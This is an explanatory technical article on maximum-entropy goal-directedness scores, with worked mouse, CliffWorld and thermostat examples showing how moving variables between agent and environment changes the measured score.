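# How maximum-entropy goal-directedness scores change when variables move between agent and environment: worked examples

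## How maximum-entropy goal-directedness is calculated

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a goal. The system can be an animal, a thermostat, a computer program or anything else whose choices an observer can write down as variables. A score of zero means that the supposed goal predicts those choices no better than uniform guessing, and higher scores mean better predictions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced the measure and algorithms for computing it.

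The idea behind maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing a goal to a system makes sense when it helps to predict what the system does. AI safety researchers want to quantify goal-directedness because many of the harms they worry about would come from systems that pursue goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) still found no established way to attribute goals reliably to such systems, and they list MEG among several recent attempts. A MEG score depends on which variables the analyst assigns to the system and which to its surroundings, so the same thermostat or language model can get different scores under different descriptions.

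### The causal model

The calculation starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its parents.

MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse as their running example. The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or right with probability one half each. It observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. The example has three variables: the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's move (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). S influences D, and S and D together determine T.

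To test for a goal in this graph, the analyst picks a decision variable, which is treated as the system's choice, and a target variable, which the supposed goal is about. Here these are D and T. The parents of a decision are its inputs, so the mouse's move has one input, S. The analyst then adds a utility function, which assigns a number to each value of the target, with higher numbers for outcomes that the system supposedly prefers. The enlarged graph is a causal influence diagram, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* as a causal network with separate random, decision and utility variables. They doubt that any score of this kind can be objective.

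A policy gives the probability of each option for each value of the inputs. The mouse's actual behaviour is one policy, and the uniform policy, which gives every option the same probability whatever the input, is another. Suppose getting the cheese is worth +1, not getting it is worth −1, and the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility, the average over many runs, is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

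### Entropy and nats

MEG grades a prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the system took. A probability of 100% gives a grade of ln 1 = 0, and 50% gives ln 0.5 = −0.693. The grade falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, and one fair coin flip carries 0.693 nats of information.

Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is the average of −ln p over the policy's choices, where p is the probability of the option chosen. A 50/50 policy has an entropy of 0.693 nats, an 80/20 policy has 0.500, and a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation has zero. When there are several decisions, their entropies add up, each conditional on the inputs to that decision. This sum is the causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart introduced for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of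 inferring a reward function from behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is called causal because it conditions each action only on what the agent could have known at the time. Ordinary entropy over the whole course of events would also count the environment's randomness, and maximising it would favour actions with uncertain outcomes.

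### Building the score

A utility function on its own predicts only what a perfect optimiser would do. Real systems make mistakes, and a measure that recognised only perfect optimisers would assign no goal-directedness to a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build one model of behaviour for each level of competence, meaning each expected utility that some policy can attain. Each model is the most random policy that attains exactly that expected utility.

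Choosing the most random policy follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies the known constraints, because any less random one adds an assumption that the constraints do not support. Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification, which is that the maximum-entropy choice minimizes the expected prediction loss if an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data.

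In the mouse example, an expected utility of 0.6 requires an average success rate of 0.8. The mouse can reach that average by succeeding 80% of the time on each side, or by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.500 nats, and the second has ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.673 = 0.337 nats. The maximum-entropy principle rules out the second policy because its lower entropy reflects a preference for the left, which isn't part of the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese.

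Repeating this at every attainable level produces a family of policies, which runs from thorough avoidance of the goal through uniform guessing to optimal pursuit. The MEG score takes the member of the family that best predicts the system's actual decisions and subtracts the accuracy of uniform guessing:

MEG(π) = max over π′ in the family of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | inputs of D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, the sum runs over its decision variables, and n_D is the number of options for decision D. E_π is the average over the situations and choices that π produces. An analyst who has recordings of the system but not its policy can average over the recordings instead, but must still be able to run other policies in the same environment to build the family.

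For a single decision every member of the family has the same mathematical form, a softmax (or Boltzmann) policy:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d when the input is s, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is uniform. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best option, and in the limit it chooses only that option, splitting evenly between ties. For any positive β, mistakes that lose less expected utility are more likely than those that lose more. When β is negative, the policy favours worse options.

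Finding the best predictor therefore only requires finding the best value of β. MacDermott and colleagues show that predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. They also show that its slope equals the system's expected utility minus that of the softmax policy, so accuracy is highest where the two are equal. For a given utility function, the score thus depends on the system's behaviour only through the expected utility it achieves, which is why the lopsided mouse and the even-handed one get the same score.

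### The mouse in numbers

The mouse's two options have expected utilities of +1 (towards the cheese) and −1 (away from it). The softmax policy moves towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 1 / (1 + e^−2β)

Setting this to 0.8 gives e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2. The expected log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.179 − 0.322 = −0.50

Uniform guessing has an expected log-probability of ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the best β is infinite, the model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

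The scale is far from linear. The same arithmetic gives a mouse with a 60% success rate 0.02 nats and one with a 90% success rate 0.37. (Apart from the 80% mouse, the perfect mouse and the published CliffWorld results, the scores in the worked examples, including those for the thermostat, the reinforcement-learning policy and the language model, come from applying the published definition to new cases. They are in nats, and no paper reports them.)

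MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Each run of the 80% mouse provides weak evidence, adding 0.193 nats on average to the log-likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses. Twenty runs add about 3.85 nats, so the moves are then roughly 47 times as likely under the goal-directed policy as under the random one.

### Several decisions in a row

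When a system acts repeatedly, the value of an early move depends on what comes later. MacDermott and colleagues handle this in Markov decision processes, step-by-step problems in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next and is the input to the current decision. The softmax form survives, with a "soft Q-function" in place of the expected utility of each option. The algorithm computes it backwards. At the last step, Q is simply the expected utility of each move. At every earlier step it is

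Q(d, s) = E[ U + (1/β) × ln Σ_d′ exp(β × Q_next(d′, s_next)) ]

which adds the utility of the present step to a softened maximum over the moves available at the next one. The softening means that the model expects its own later choices to be as error-prone as its present one. Gains in predictive accuracy add up over the decisions, so a long task can produce scores far above 0.69.

### Three properties

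MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it does not change the MEG score. Utilities have no natural unit, so a measure that changed with the unit would be arbitrary. If the cheese is worth 100 and its absence 0, the best-fitting β for the 80% mouse falls from 0.693 to 0.0139, but the predicted probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is still 0.19. Ziebart's earlier formula, applied directly to a known utility function, lacks this property. For the perfect mouse it gives a predictive accuracy of −0.13, and doubling the utilities raises this to −0.018 even though the mouse's behaviour is unchanged.

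The score cannot fall below zero, because the uniform policy always belongs to the family and predicts as well as uniform guessing. It cannot exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options, because the logarithm of a predicted probability is at most ln 1 = 0. This upper bound is ln 2 = 0.69 for one two-way choice and 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 for ten of them. A system reaches it by following the only optimal policy. A uniformly random system scores zero, but a predictable one can too. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, as it would by choosing at random, so its score with respect to the cheese is zero.

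A system scores zero with respect to anything it cannot affect. If no causal path leads from the decisions to the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random of these policies is the uniform one. For example, a mouse that turns left before every storm still scores zero with respect to tomorrow's weather, because its turns don't affect the weather.

The factor in the rescaling result can be negative. Multiplying the utilities by −1 turns a cheese-seeker into a cheese-avoider without changing the score, so a mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69. The score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to happen by accident, and always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that policies that do worse than random could be given a negative sign, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. In *Evaluating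 the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), who want to separate goal-directedness from capability, use a different measure that is negative for worse-than-random performance.

### Known and unknown utility functions

The mouse calculation assumed a known utility function, but often the utility function is unknown. For example, someone may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues define an unknown-utility score, which is the highest MEG score across a class of utility functions. The class can consist of all utility functions over a chosen target. With the cheese as the target, there are only three meaningfully different kinds: those that favour cheese, those that favour its absence and those that are indifferent. The first two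 each give the 80% mouse a score of 0.19 and the third gives it zero, so its unknown-utility score is also 0.19.

With richer targets, the known-utility and unknown-utility scores can differ, but the unknown-utility score is always at least as high if the class of utility functions contains the known one. The target may also need to include some of the system's inputs. For example, a robot that fetches whatever its owner names seems to have no consistent goal if the target includes only the objects it brings back, but its goal-directedness shows once the target also includes the instruction.

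If the decisions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer variable, the score with respect to the nearer variable is at least as high as the score with respect to the distant outcome. An analyst who suspects a plan for next week can therefore look for evidence of it in tomorrow's events.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 0.3 probability of carrying the agent one square further up, towards the cliff, than its chosen move would. The goal square gives a reward of +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The known-utility score uses this reward. For the unknown-utility score, a small neural network represents the utility function over squares, and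 the algorithm adjusts the network and β together to predict the agent's moves as well as possible.

One experiment varied how good the agent was. An ε-greedy policy moves at random with probability ε and otherwise makes the best move.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
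| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. More surprisingly, an agent that moves at random only a tenth of the time scores 26.1 with the best utility function the algorithm could find, but 2.4 with the actual reward. The softmax form probably accounts for much of this gap. A softmax agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, whereas an ε-greedy agent is as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Its few random moves lose it a lot of reward, and a far more random softmax policy can earn the same amount. The learned utility function can assign smaller losses to those mistakes.

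In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied the task's difficulty. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the back column, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

These scores are much larger than the mouse's because the agent makes many decisions. If each step offers four moves, each step can add at most ln 4 = 1.386 nats, so a score of 37.8 needs at least 28 steps. MacDermott and colleagues adapted an algorithm from the software library imitation. A tutorial for that library runs a smaller CliffWorld for 40 steps, which would make the maximum score 55.5 if each step again offers four moves.

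With the true reward as the utility function, an optimal agent scores about half as much on the four-square goal as on the one-square goal. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, because more of the possible policies would have succeeded anyway. A mouse with four directions to choose from makes the point exactly. If one direction leads to cheese, a mouse that always finds it scores ln 4 = 1.386. If two directions do, the best model of a cheese-seeker can only split its prediction between them, and the score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.693. Three good directions give 0.288, and four give nothing. In each case the score of the perfect mouse is −ln c, where c is the chance rate, the probability of reaching the goal by choosing uniformly at random. For a mouse with success rate s the score is

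s × ln(s/c) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − c))

This shortcut works when the goal is either met or not, the decisions determine whether the system meets it, and the chance rate is the same for every input. With s = 0.8 and c = 0.5, it gives 0.19, as before.

The CliffWorld score generally falls as the goal widens, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the fourth goal square is added. MacDermott and colleagues describe the overall trend as a decrease and do not discuss the rise. The rise is not due to chance, because the known-utility calculation has no random element. The softmax form may explain it. For an optimal agent the best β is infinite, and the model then gives equal probability to all moves that tie for best, so each tie along the agent's path lowers the score. A wider goal tends to create ties, but a new goal square can also break one by making a move toward it strictly better than a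 move that was previously just as good. The algorithm also only approaches an infinite β, so where it stopped may have affected the scores.

The unknown-utility scores barely change, staying between 32 and 35. MacDermott and colleagues mapped where the agents spent their time and found that the optimal policy for the four-square goal keeps heading for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's moves much better than the actual reward does. Few policies do well on that narrower goal, so doing well on it is strong evidence of goal-directedness.

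In the one-square version, the unknown-utility score (34.3) is lower than the known-utility score (37.8), although a maximum over many utility functions should not be lower than the value for one of them. The gap exceeds the margin of ± 2.6, which MacDermott and colleagues give as two standard deviations. The shortfall occurs because training a neural network can end at a good solution that isn't the best one, so the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound on the true unknown-utility score.

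## What it means to move a variable across the boundary

MacDermott and colleagues let an analyst propose any variables in a causal graph as the decisions and any variables as the target, and more than one choice is often reasonable. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) describes a common case from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Programs that learn to play video games usually shrink the high-resolution screen image before a neural network processes it. The program runs the same way whether an analyst counts the shrinking as part of the agent, which then observes the full image, or as part of the environment, which then supplies the smaller one.

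An analyst can change a description of this kind in four ways: by relabelling a variable, absorbing a component, changing a decision's inputs or moving the target. None of these changes alters the physical system, but each can change the MEG score.

### Relabelling a variable

Moving a variable across the boundary means relabelling a chance variable (one that the causal influence diagram treats as random) as a decision variable, or the reverse, without changing any actual probability.

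Turning a chance variable X into a decision has three effects on the calculation. The sum in the MEG formula gains a term for X, so the ceiling rises by the logarithm of the number of values X can take. The goal-pursuing models can now set X to serve the goal, whereas before they used its actual probabilities. Uniform guessing now randomises X too.

Suppose that there is a gate in front of the cheese, and that it is open in every run. The mouse sees both the gate and the cheese, moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and can reach it only through an open gate. If the gate belongs to the environment, the success rate s is 0.8, the chance rate c is 0.5 and the score is 0.19, as for the mouse without a gate. If the analyst relabels the gate as a decision of a mouse-and-gate system, uniform guessing opens it only half the time, and c falls to 0.25. The success rate is still 0.8, so the score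 is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.75) = 0.931 − 0.264 = 0.67

The score more than triples because the open gate now counts as something the system got right.

The appropriate label for a variable can depend on which other variables are in the graph. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental procedure for finding decisions, which looks for variables that adapt when their consequences change. They apply it to a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the graph, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the analyst leaves out correctness. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

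### Absorbing a component

Absorbing a component means counting it as part of the system and describing only what enters and leaves the enlarged system. The internal variables disappear from the graph, and the analyst averages over them:

P(output | input) = Σ P(internal | input) × P(output | internal, input)

This is safe if the internal variables affect the rest of the world only through the output. Otherwise they become hidden common causes, and the remaining arrows no longer account for all the correlations.

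In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse cannot see it. Choosing right leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. A mouse that always chooses right is therefore making the better choice, and its score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

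Now let the system be the mouse and the ice together. Its output is the square where the mouse ends up, which is the right-hand one 75% of the time. The score becomes

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.13

The mouse finds the cheese 70% of the time under both descriptions. Moving the ice from the environment into the agent lowers the score because the slips now count as the agent's own errors.

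Absorbing can also change which goal seems natural. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor picks actions and a critic estimates how much reward each will bring. Kenton and colleagues model these as two agents, with the actor following the critic's estimates and the critic aiming for accuracy. They also give a coarser description with a single agent that acts to get reward, and they regard both descriptions as accurate. However, a detailed graph that treats only the critic as an agent is wrong. A standard analysis of that graph would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, although that is what the system does.

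### Changing the inputs or the target

A decision's inputs determine what information a goal-pursuing model can use. In the diagrams of Kenton and colleagues, an arrow into a decision means that the information is available, whether or not the system uses it. An arrow into any other variable means actual influence. If a mouse sees the cheese but ignores it, an influence diagram still needs an arrow from the cheese to the mouse's move, while an ordinary causal graph doesn't.

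That unused arrow can change the score a lot. Suppose the cheese is on the left 80% of the time and the mouse always turns left. If the mouse cannot see the cheese, always turning left is the best it can do, and it scores 0.69. If it can see the cheese, it could succeed every time. The best-fitting model is then a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the score is 0.19. Under both descriptions, the success rate is 0.8 and the chance rate is 0.5.

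An analyst may drop an input only if the decision does not depend on it once the other inputs are known. For example, the original mouse follows the cheese 80% of the time when both sides are equally likely. Without the cheese's position as an input, no policy could succeed more than half the time, so the description could not account for the mouse's 80% success rate.

Moving the target changes what the supposed goal is about but not the decisions or their inputs. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always turns left scores zero with respect to the cheese but 0.69 with respect to the square where it ends up.

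### Physical changes

A physical change alters at least one of the actual probabilities. For example, training the mouse until it reaches the cheese 90% of the time raises the score from 0.19 to 0.37. One way to tell a physical change from a relabelling is to check old recordings of the system, which still describe it after a relabelling but not after training.

The effect of a physical change depends on whether the system can adapt to it, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that an agent knows about when it settles on a policy from changes that come later. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the opposite way 75% of the time. A mouse that knows this switches to choosing left and still finds the cheese in 70% of runs. A mouse that does not know keeps choosing right and finds it in only 30%. Both score 0.69, the same as before the ice changed, because MEG gives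 the same score for always making the worse choice as for always making the better one. Relabelling a gate, however, can triple the score without any physical change.

### What happens to the success and chance rates

Jiang lists which quantities in reinforcement learning depend on the boundary. Value functions do, because they assign an expected future reward to each situation the agent can distinguish, and the boundary affects which situations those are. The optimal policy and the reward it earns also depend on the boundary. The expected return of a fixed policy, which is its average total reward from the usual starting conditions, does not. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the total rewards, without deciding where the agent ends.

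An example from Jiang shows how much the optimal policy can change. A task ends with a reward of 1 with probability p, where p is at least one half and depends on the agent's earlier actions. The best policy maximizes p. A second version of the task replaces the final lottery with two states, A (with probability p) and B, and lets the agent choose between two actions, one of which earns the reward in A and the other in B. If the agent cannot tell the states apart, it should always choose the action for A, which succeeds with probability p, so its task is the same as before. If it can, it can always earn the reward, so it has no reason to care about p and its earlier actions can be arbitrary.

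Theoretical guarantees can change as well. Jiang shows that, for a toy problem with only one possible action and an average reward of 0.5, a standard lower bound on performance is 0.5 under one description and −0.5 under another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites this work to support the broader claim that all agency is relative to a frame of reference.

For MEG, the success rate s is the expected return of a fixed policy, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for missing it, so relabelling does not change s. The chance rate c is the expected return of the uniform policy, and relabelling changes what that policy randomises. It randomises only the mouse's moves when the gate is in the environment, but also randomises the gate when the gate is in the system. Relabelling therefore changes c, except when the variable makes no difference to how often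 random choices succeed.

Changing the inputs leaves both rates the same but changes the best success rate that any policy could reach. For the mouse that always turns left, this maximum is 0.8 if it cannot see the cheese and 1 if it can.

### Deriving the score from the two rates

The shortcut formula for a goal that is either met or not needs only these two rates, and it also covers several decisions in a row:

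MEG = s × ln(s/c) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − c))

The formula holds when three conditions are met. The starting situation and the choices must fully determine the outcome. Every decision must be able to depend on everything relevant that has happened so far. The chance rate must be the same for every starting situation.

To derive it, take one starting situation with N possible sequences of choices, a fraction c of which succeed. Gleave and Toyer prove that when outcomes are deterministic, the maximum-entropy policy gives each sequence a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and β is the rationality parameter, every successful sequence has a weight of e^β and every failed one a weight of 1. The model's success rate is therefore

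c × e^β / (c × e^β + 1 − c)

The best-fitting β makes the model's probability of success equal to s, because the best model always has the same expected utility as the actual system. The model divides the probability s equally among the cN successful sequences, and 1 − s equally among the (1 − c)N failed ones. Uniform guessing gives every sequence a probability of 1/N, so a successful run is s/c times as likely under the goal-pursuing model and contributes ln(s/c) to the score. A failed run contributes ln((1 − s)/(1 − c)). Weighting these contributions by how often the system succeeds and fails gives the formula. If c is the same from every start, one value of β fits all starts, and the formula also holds on average across them.

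For a single decision with k options, one best and the others equally bad, c is 1/k and s is the rate of choosing the best option. A mouse that picks the one right direction out of four 80% of the time scores 0.67, the same as the mouse-and-gate system, where one of four combinations is right. The calculation still works when noise follows the decision, provided the best option has the same advantage for every input, because s counts good choices rather than good results. That is why the calculation for the mouse and the ice used 0.75, the rate of ending up on the better square, instead of 0.70, the rate of finding the cheese.

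### Where the formula fails

The formula no longer holds when random events occur between steps. Suppose a mouse first chooses between a safe path and a gamble, and then turns left or right. On the safe path, exactly one turn leads to cheese. The gamble leads half the time to a room with cheese on both sides and half the time to a room with none. A mouse that chooses at random finds cheese half the time, so c = 0.5. A mouse that always takes the safe path and the correct turn has s = 1, and the formula gives 0.69. But no other policy always succeeds, so the true score is the maximum for two binary decisions, 2 × ln 2 = 1.39.

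The formula is wrong because it counts lucky gambles among the ways to succeed. This implicitly compares the mouse with a model that gambles half the time and is always lucky. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that applying the exponential rule to whole sequences of events amounts to assuming that the agent has some control over chance.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an agent that can reach a reward of 1 safely in two steps or try a shortcut, which leads with equal probability to the same reward or to a loss of 100. The faulty rule penalizes the shortcut's reliance on luck by only ln 2. If later rewards are discounted enough, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, even though the safe path always has the higher expected return. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) avoids the problem by switching from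 the entropy of whole paths to causal entropy when the environment is random. For MEG, the remedy is to compute the soft Q-function backwards, step by step.

Redescribing the environment as deterministic does not help. Jiang discusses a construction that does this for any environment by drawing all the random numbers in advance and storing them in the starting state. For the mouse, a coin flipped before the start could determine where the gamble leads. As long as the mouse cannot see the coin, its score is still 1.39. If it could see the coin and still always played safe, its score would fall to 0.84. This is the average of 0.29 for heads, when three of the four sequences of choices succeed, and 1.39 for tails, when only one does.

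The formula also fails when a later decision lacks information that an earlier one had. Suppose a scout mouse sees the cheese and points left or right, and a runner mouse sees only the scout. The scout always points at the cheese and the runner always follows. With the pair as the system, s = 1 and c = 0.5, so the formula gives 0.69. But the runner can succeed every time only if the signal reveals where the cheese is, so a model of a perfect pair cannot make the signal random. It can use either of two codes (the scout points at the cheese and the runner follows, or the scout points away and the runner goes the other way). The code the mice actually use predicts both choices with certainty, so the true score is 1.39. If the runner could also see the cheese, the signal would not matter, and the score would be 0.69.

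The two codes also show that more than one maximum-entropy policy can have the same success rate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the maximum-entropy policy for a given success rate is unique only for Markov decision processes, in which the agent observes the full current state at each decision.

### Tracking and constancy

Whatever the target, the score for a single decision is limited by how predictable the decision is. No model can predict a choice better, on average, than the choice's true probabilities do. Their expected log-probability is −H(D | inputs), where H(D | inputs) is the entropy of the decision once the inputs are known. With k options, it follows that

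MEG ≤ ln k − H(D | inputs)

Adding and subtracting H(D), the entropy of the decision when the inputs are unknown, splits this limit into two parts:

ln k − H(D | inputs) = [H(D) − H(D | inputs)] + [ln k − H(D)]

The difference H(D) − H(D | inputs) is the mutual information between the decision and its inputs. It measures tracking, meaning how much the system's choices vary with what it observes. The difference ln k − H(D) measures constancy, meaning how strongly the system favours some options regardless of input. The table gives both quantities for four mice, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side.

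| Mouse | Tracking | Constancy | Limit | Score for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reaches it 80% of the time on each side | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Reaches it always on the left, 60% of the time on the right | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

When the score is below the limit, the mouse's behaviour has a pattern that wanting cheese does not explain. For the two mice at the bottom of the table, the pattern is a preference for the left.

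Tracking and constancy both depend on the situations the system meets, so neither is a fixed trait of the system. If the cheese were always on the left, and the mouse always reached it, its tracking would be zero and its constancy 0.69 nats, and its total score would still be 0.69 nats.

When there are several decisions, their limits add. The gate that is always open has no tracking and 0.69 nats of constancy, so relabelling it as a decision raises the limit for the 80% mouse from 0.19 to 0.89. The score rises to 0.67, even though the gate doesn't respond to anything.

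### Two rules about targets

The choice of target determines how much of this predictability counts towards the score. If the target is only the decision, the utility function cannot take the inputs into account, so it can at best reproduce how often the system chooses each option. The highest possible score is then ln k − H(D), the constancy part. If the target also includes the inputs, some utility function can favour the option that the system chooses in each situation, and the score reaches the full limit. For a deterministic system, H(D | inputs) is zero, so the limit is the ceiling, ln k.

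Any deterministic system therefore gets the maximum score with respect to its own output if the utility function can also depend on the inputs. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores zero with respect to its direction of movement alone, since it goes left and right equally often, but 0.69 with respect to the direction and the cheese's position together. A mouse that always runs from the cheese, or one that always turns left, would also score 0.69 with respect to both variables together. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would tell us little. They avoid the problem by choosing targets that exclude the system's actions, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

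Absorbing a variable into the system can bring the problem back unnoticed. If the target is the square where the icy mouse ends up, absorbing the ice makes the target the system's own output. A high score would then show only that the output is regular.

The other rule, which MacDermott and colleagues call the pseudo-terminal goals theorem, is why an analyst can look for a distant goal in nearer variables. They call it that because a means to an end can look like a terminal goal, something the system wants for its own sake. If a set of variables M blocks every path between the decisions and a target T in the causal graph, including paths through common causes, then the unknown-utility score with respect to T is at most the score with respect to M.

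The proof translates any utility function over T into one over M. Each value m of M gets the average utility of the outcomes it leads to:

U_M(m) = Σ_t P(T = t | M = m) × U_T(t)

Because M screens off the decisions, the probabilities P(T = t | M = m) are the same for every policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_M as under U_T, and the two functions produce the same family of maximum-entropy policies. Every model available for T is thus also available for M, and the best model for M predicts at least as well as the best model for T. (One line of the published proof has this inclusion backwards, but the argument supports the theorem as stated.)

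The inequality can be strict. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions, two of which lead to cheese, and it always takes the same one of those two. It scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with respect to the cheese and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 with respect to the square where it ends up, because wanting cheese does not explain why it prefers one cheese direction to the other.

The screening condition is essential. If a mouse sees the cheese and always reaches it, the square where it ends up does not screen off its move from whether it gets the cheese, because the cheese's position influences both. The probability of success on a given square therefore depends on the policy. It is 1 for this mouse but one half for a mouse that moves at random, so no utility function over squares alone can represent wanting cheese. This mouse scores 0.69 with respect to getting the cheese but zero with respect to the square alone, since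 it wants different squares on different occasions. The square and the cheese's position together do screen off the move from the outcome, and the score with respect to the pair is 0.69.

The theorem compares targets for a fixed set of decisions and inputs. It does not cover how the score changes when an analyst relabels a variable or absorbs a component, even if the target stays the same.

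## The thermostat: adding the sensor and the room to the system

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns on heating or cooling to keep it near a chosen level. An analyst can treat only the controller as the system, add the sensor, or add both the sensor and the room, without changing anything physical.

In this example, a room starts each run too cold or too hot, with equal probability. A sensor reads the room's state correctly 90% of the time. The controller has two settings, heat and cool, and it always heats after a cold reading and cools after a hot one. The correct setting for the room's actual state brings the room into a comfort band with probability 0.8, and the wrong setting does so with probability 0.2. If the room misses the band, it stays too cold or too hot, as it started. The supposed goal is for the room to end up in the band.

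### Three nested boundaries

If the system is only the controller, its decision is the switch setting and its only input is the sensor reading. After a cold reading, heating leads to the comfort band with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and cooling does so with probability 0.26. After a hot reading, these probabilities are reversed. The controller always takes the better option, so it scores ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum for a single binary decision. Misreadings and the room's slow response are part of the environment, so neither lowers the score.

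Absorbing the sensor makes the room's actual starting state the input. The switch setting is now correct only 90% of the time, and the score is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The misreadings now count as the system's own errors, but the room's failures to respond still don't.

Absorbing the room too makes the output the room's final state, in the band or out of it. The success rate is 0.74, and the score is

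0.74 × ln(0.74/0.5) + 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.5) = 0.290 − 0.170 = 0.120

Every failure now counts against the system, whether it began in the sensor or the room. The system also gets credit for the 2% of runs in which the sensor misreads, the controller picks the wrong setting and the room ends up comfortable anyway by luck. The room reaches the band in the same 74% of runs under all three descriptions.

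An analyst can also keep the switch in the graph instead of absorbing it, and label both the switch and the room as decisions. This doubles the ceiling to 1.386, but the score is again 0.120. The goal-pursuing models can now set the room's final state directly, which makes the switch irrelevant to the goal. The most random model therefore picks each switch setting with equal probability, and the switch contributes nothing to the score. Yet the actual switch and room are quite predictable. The setting is correct 90% of the time, and the room then responds as expected 80% of the time, so a model that used both facts could reach 0.368 + 0.193 = 0.561.

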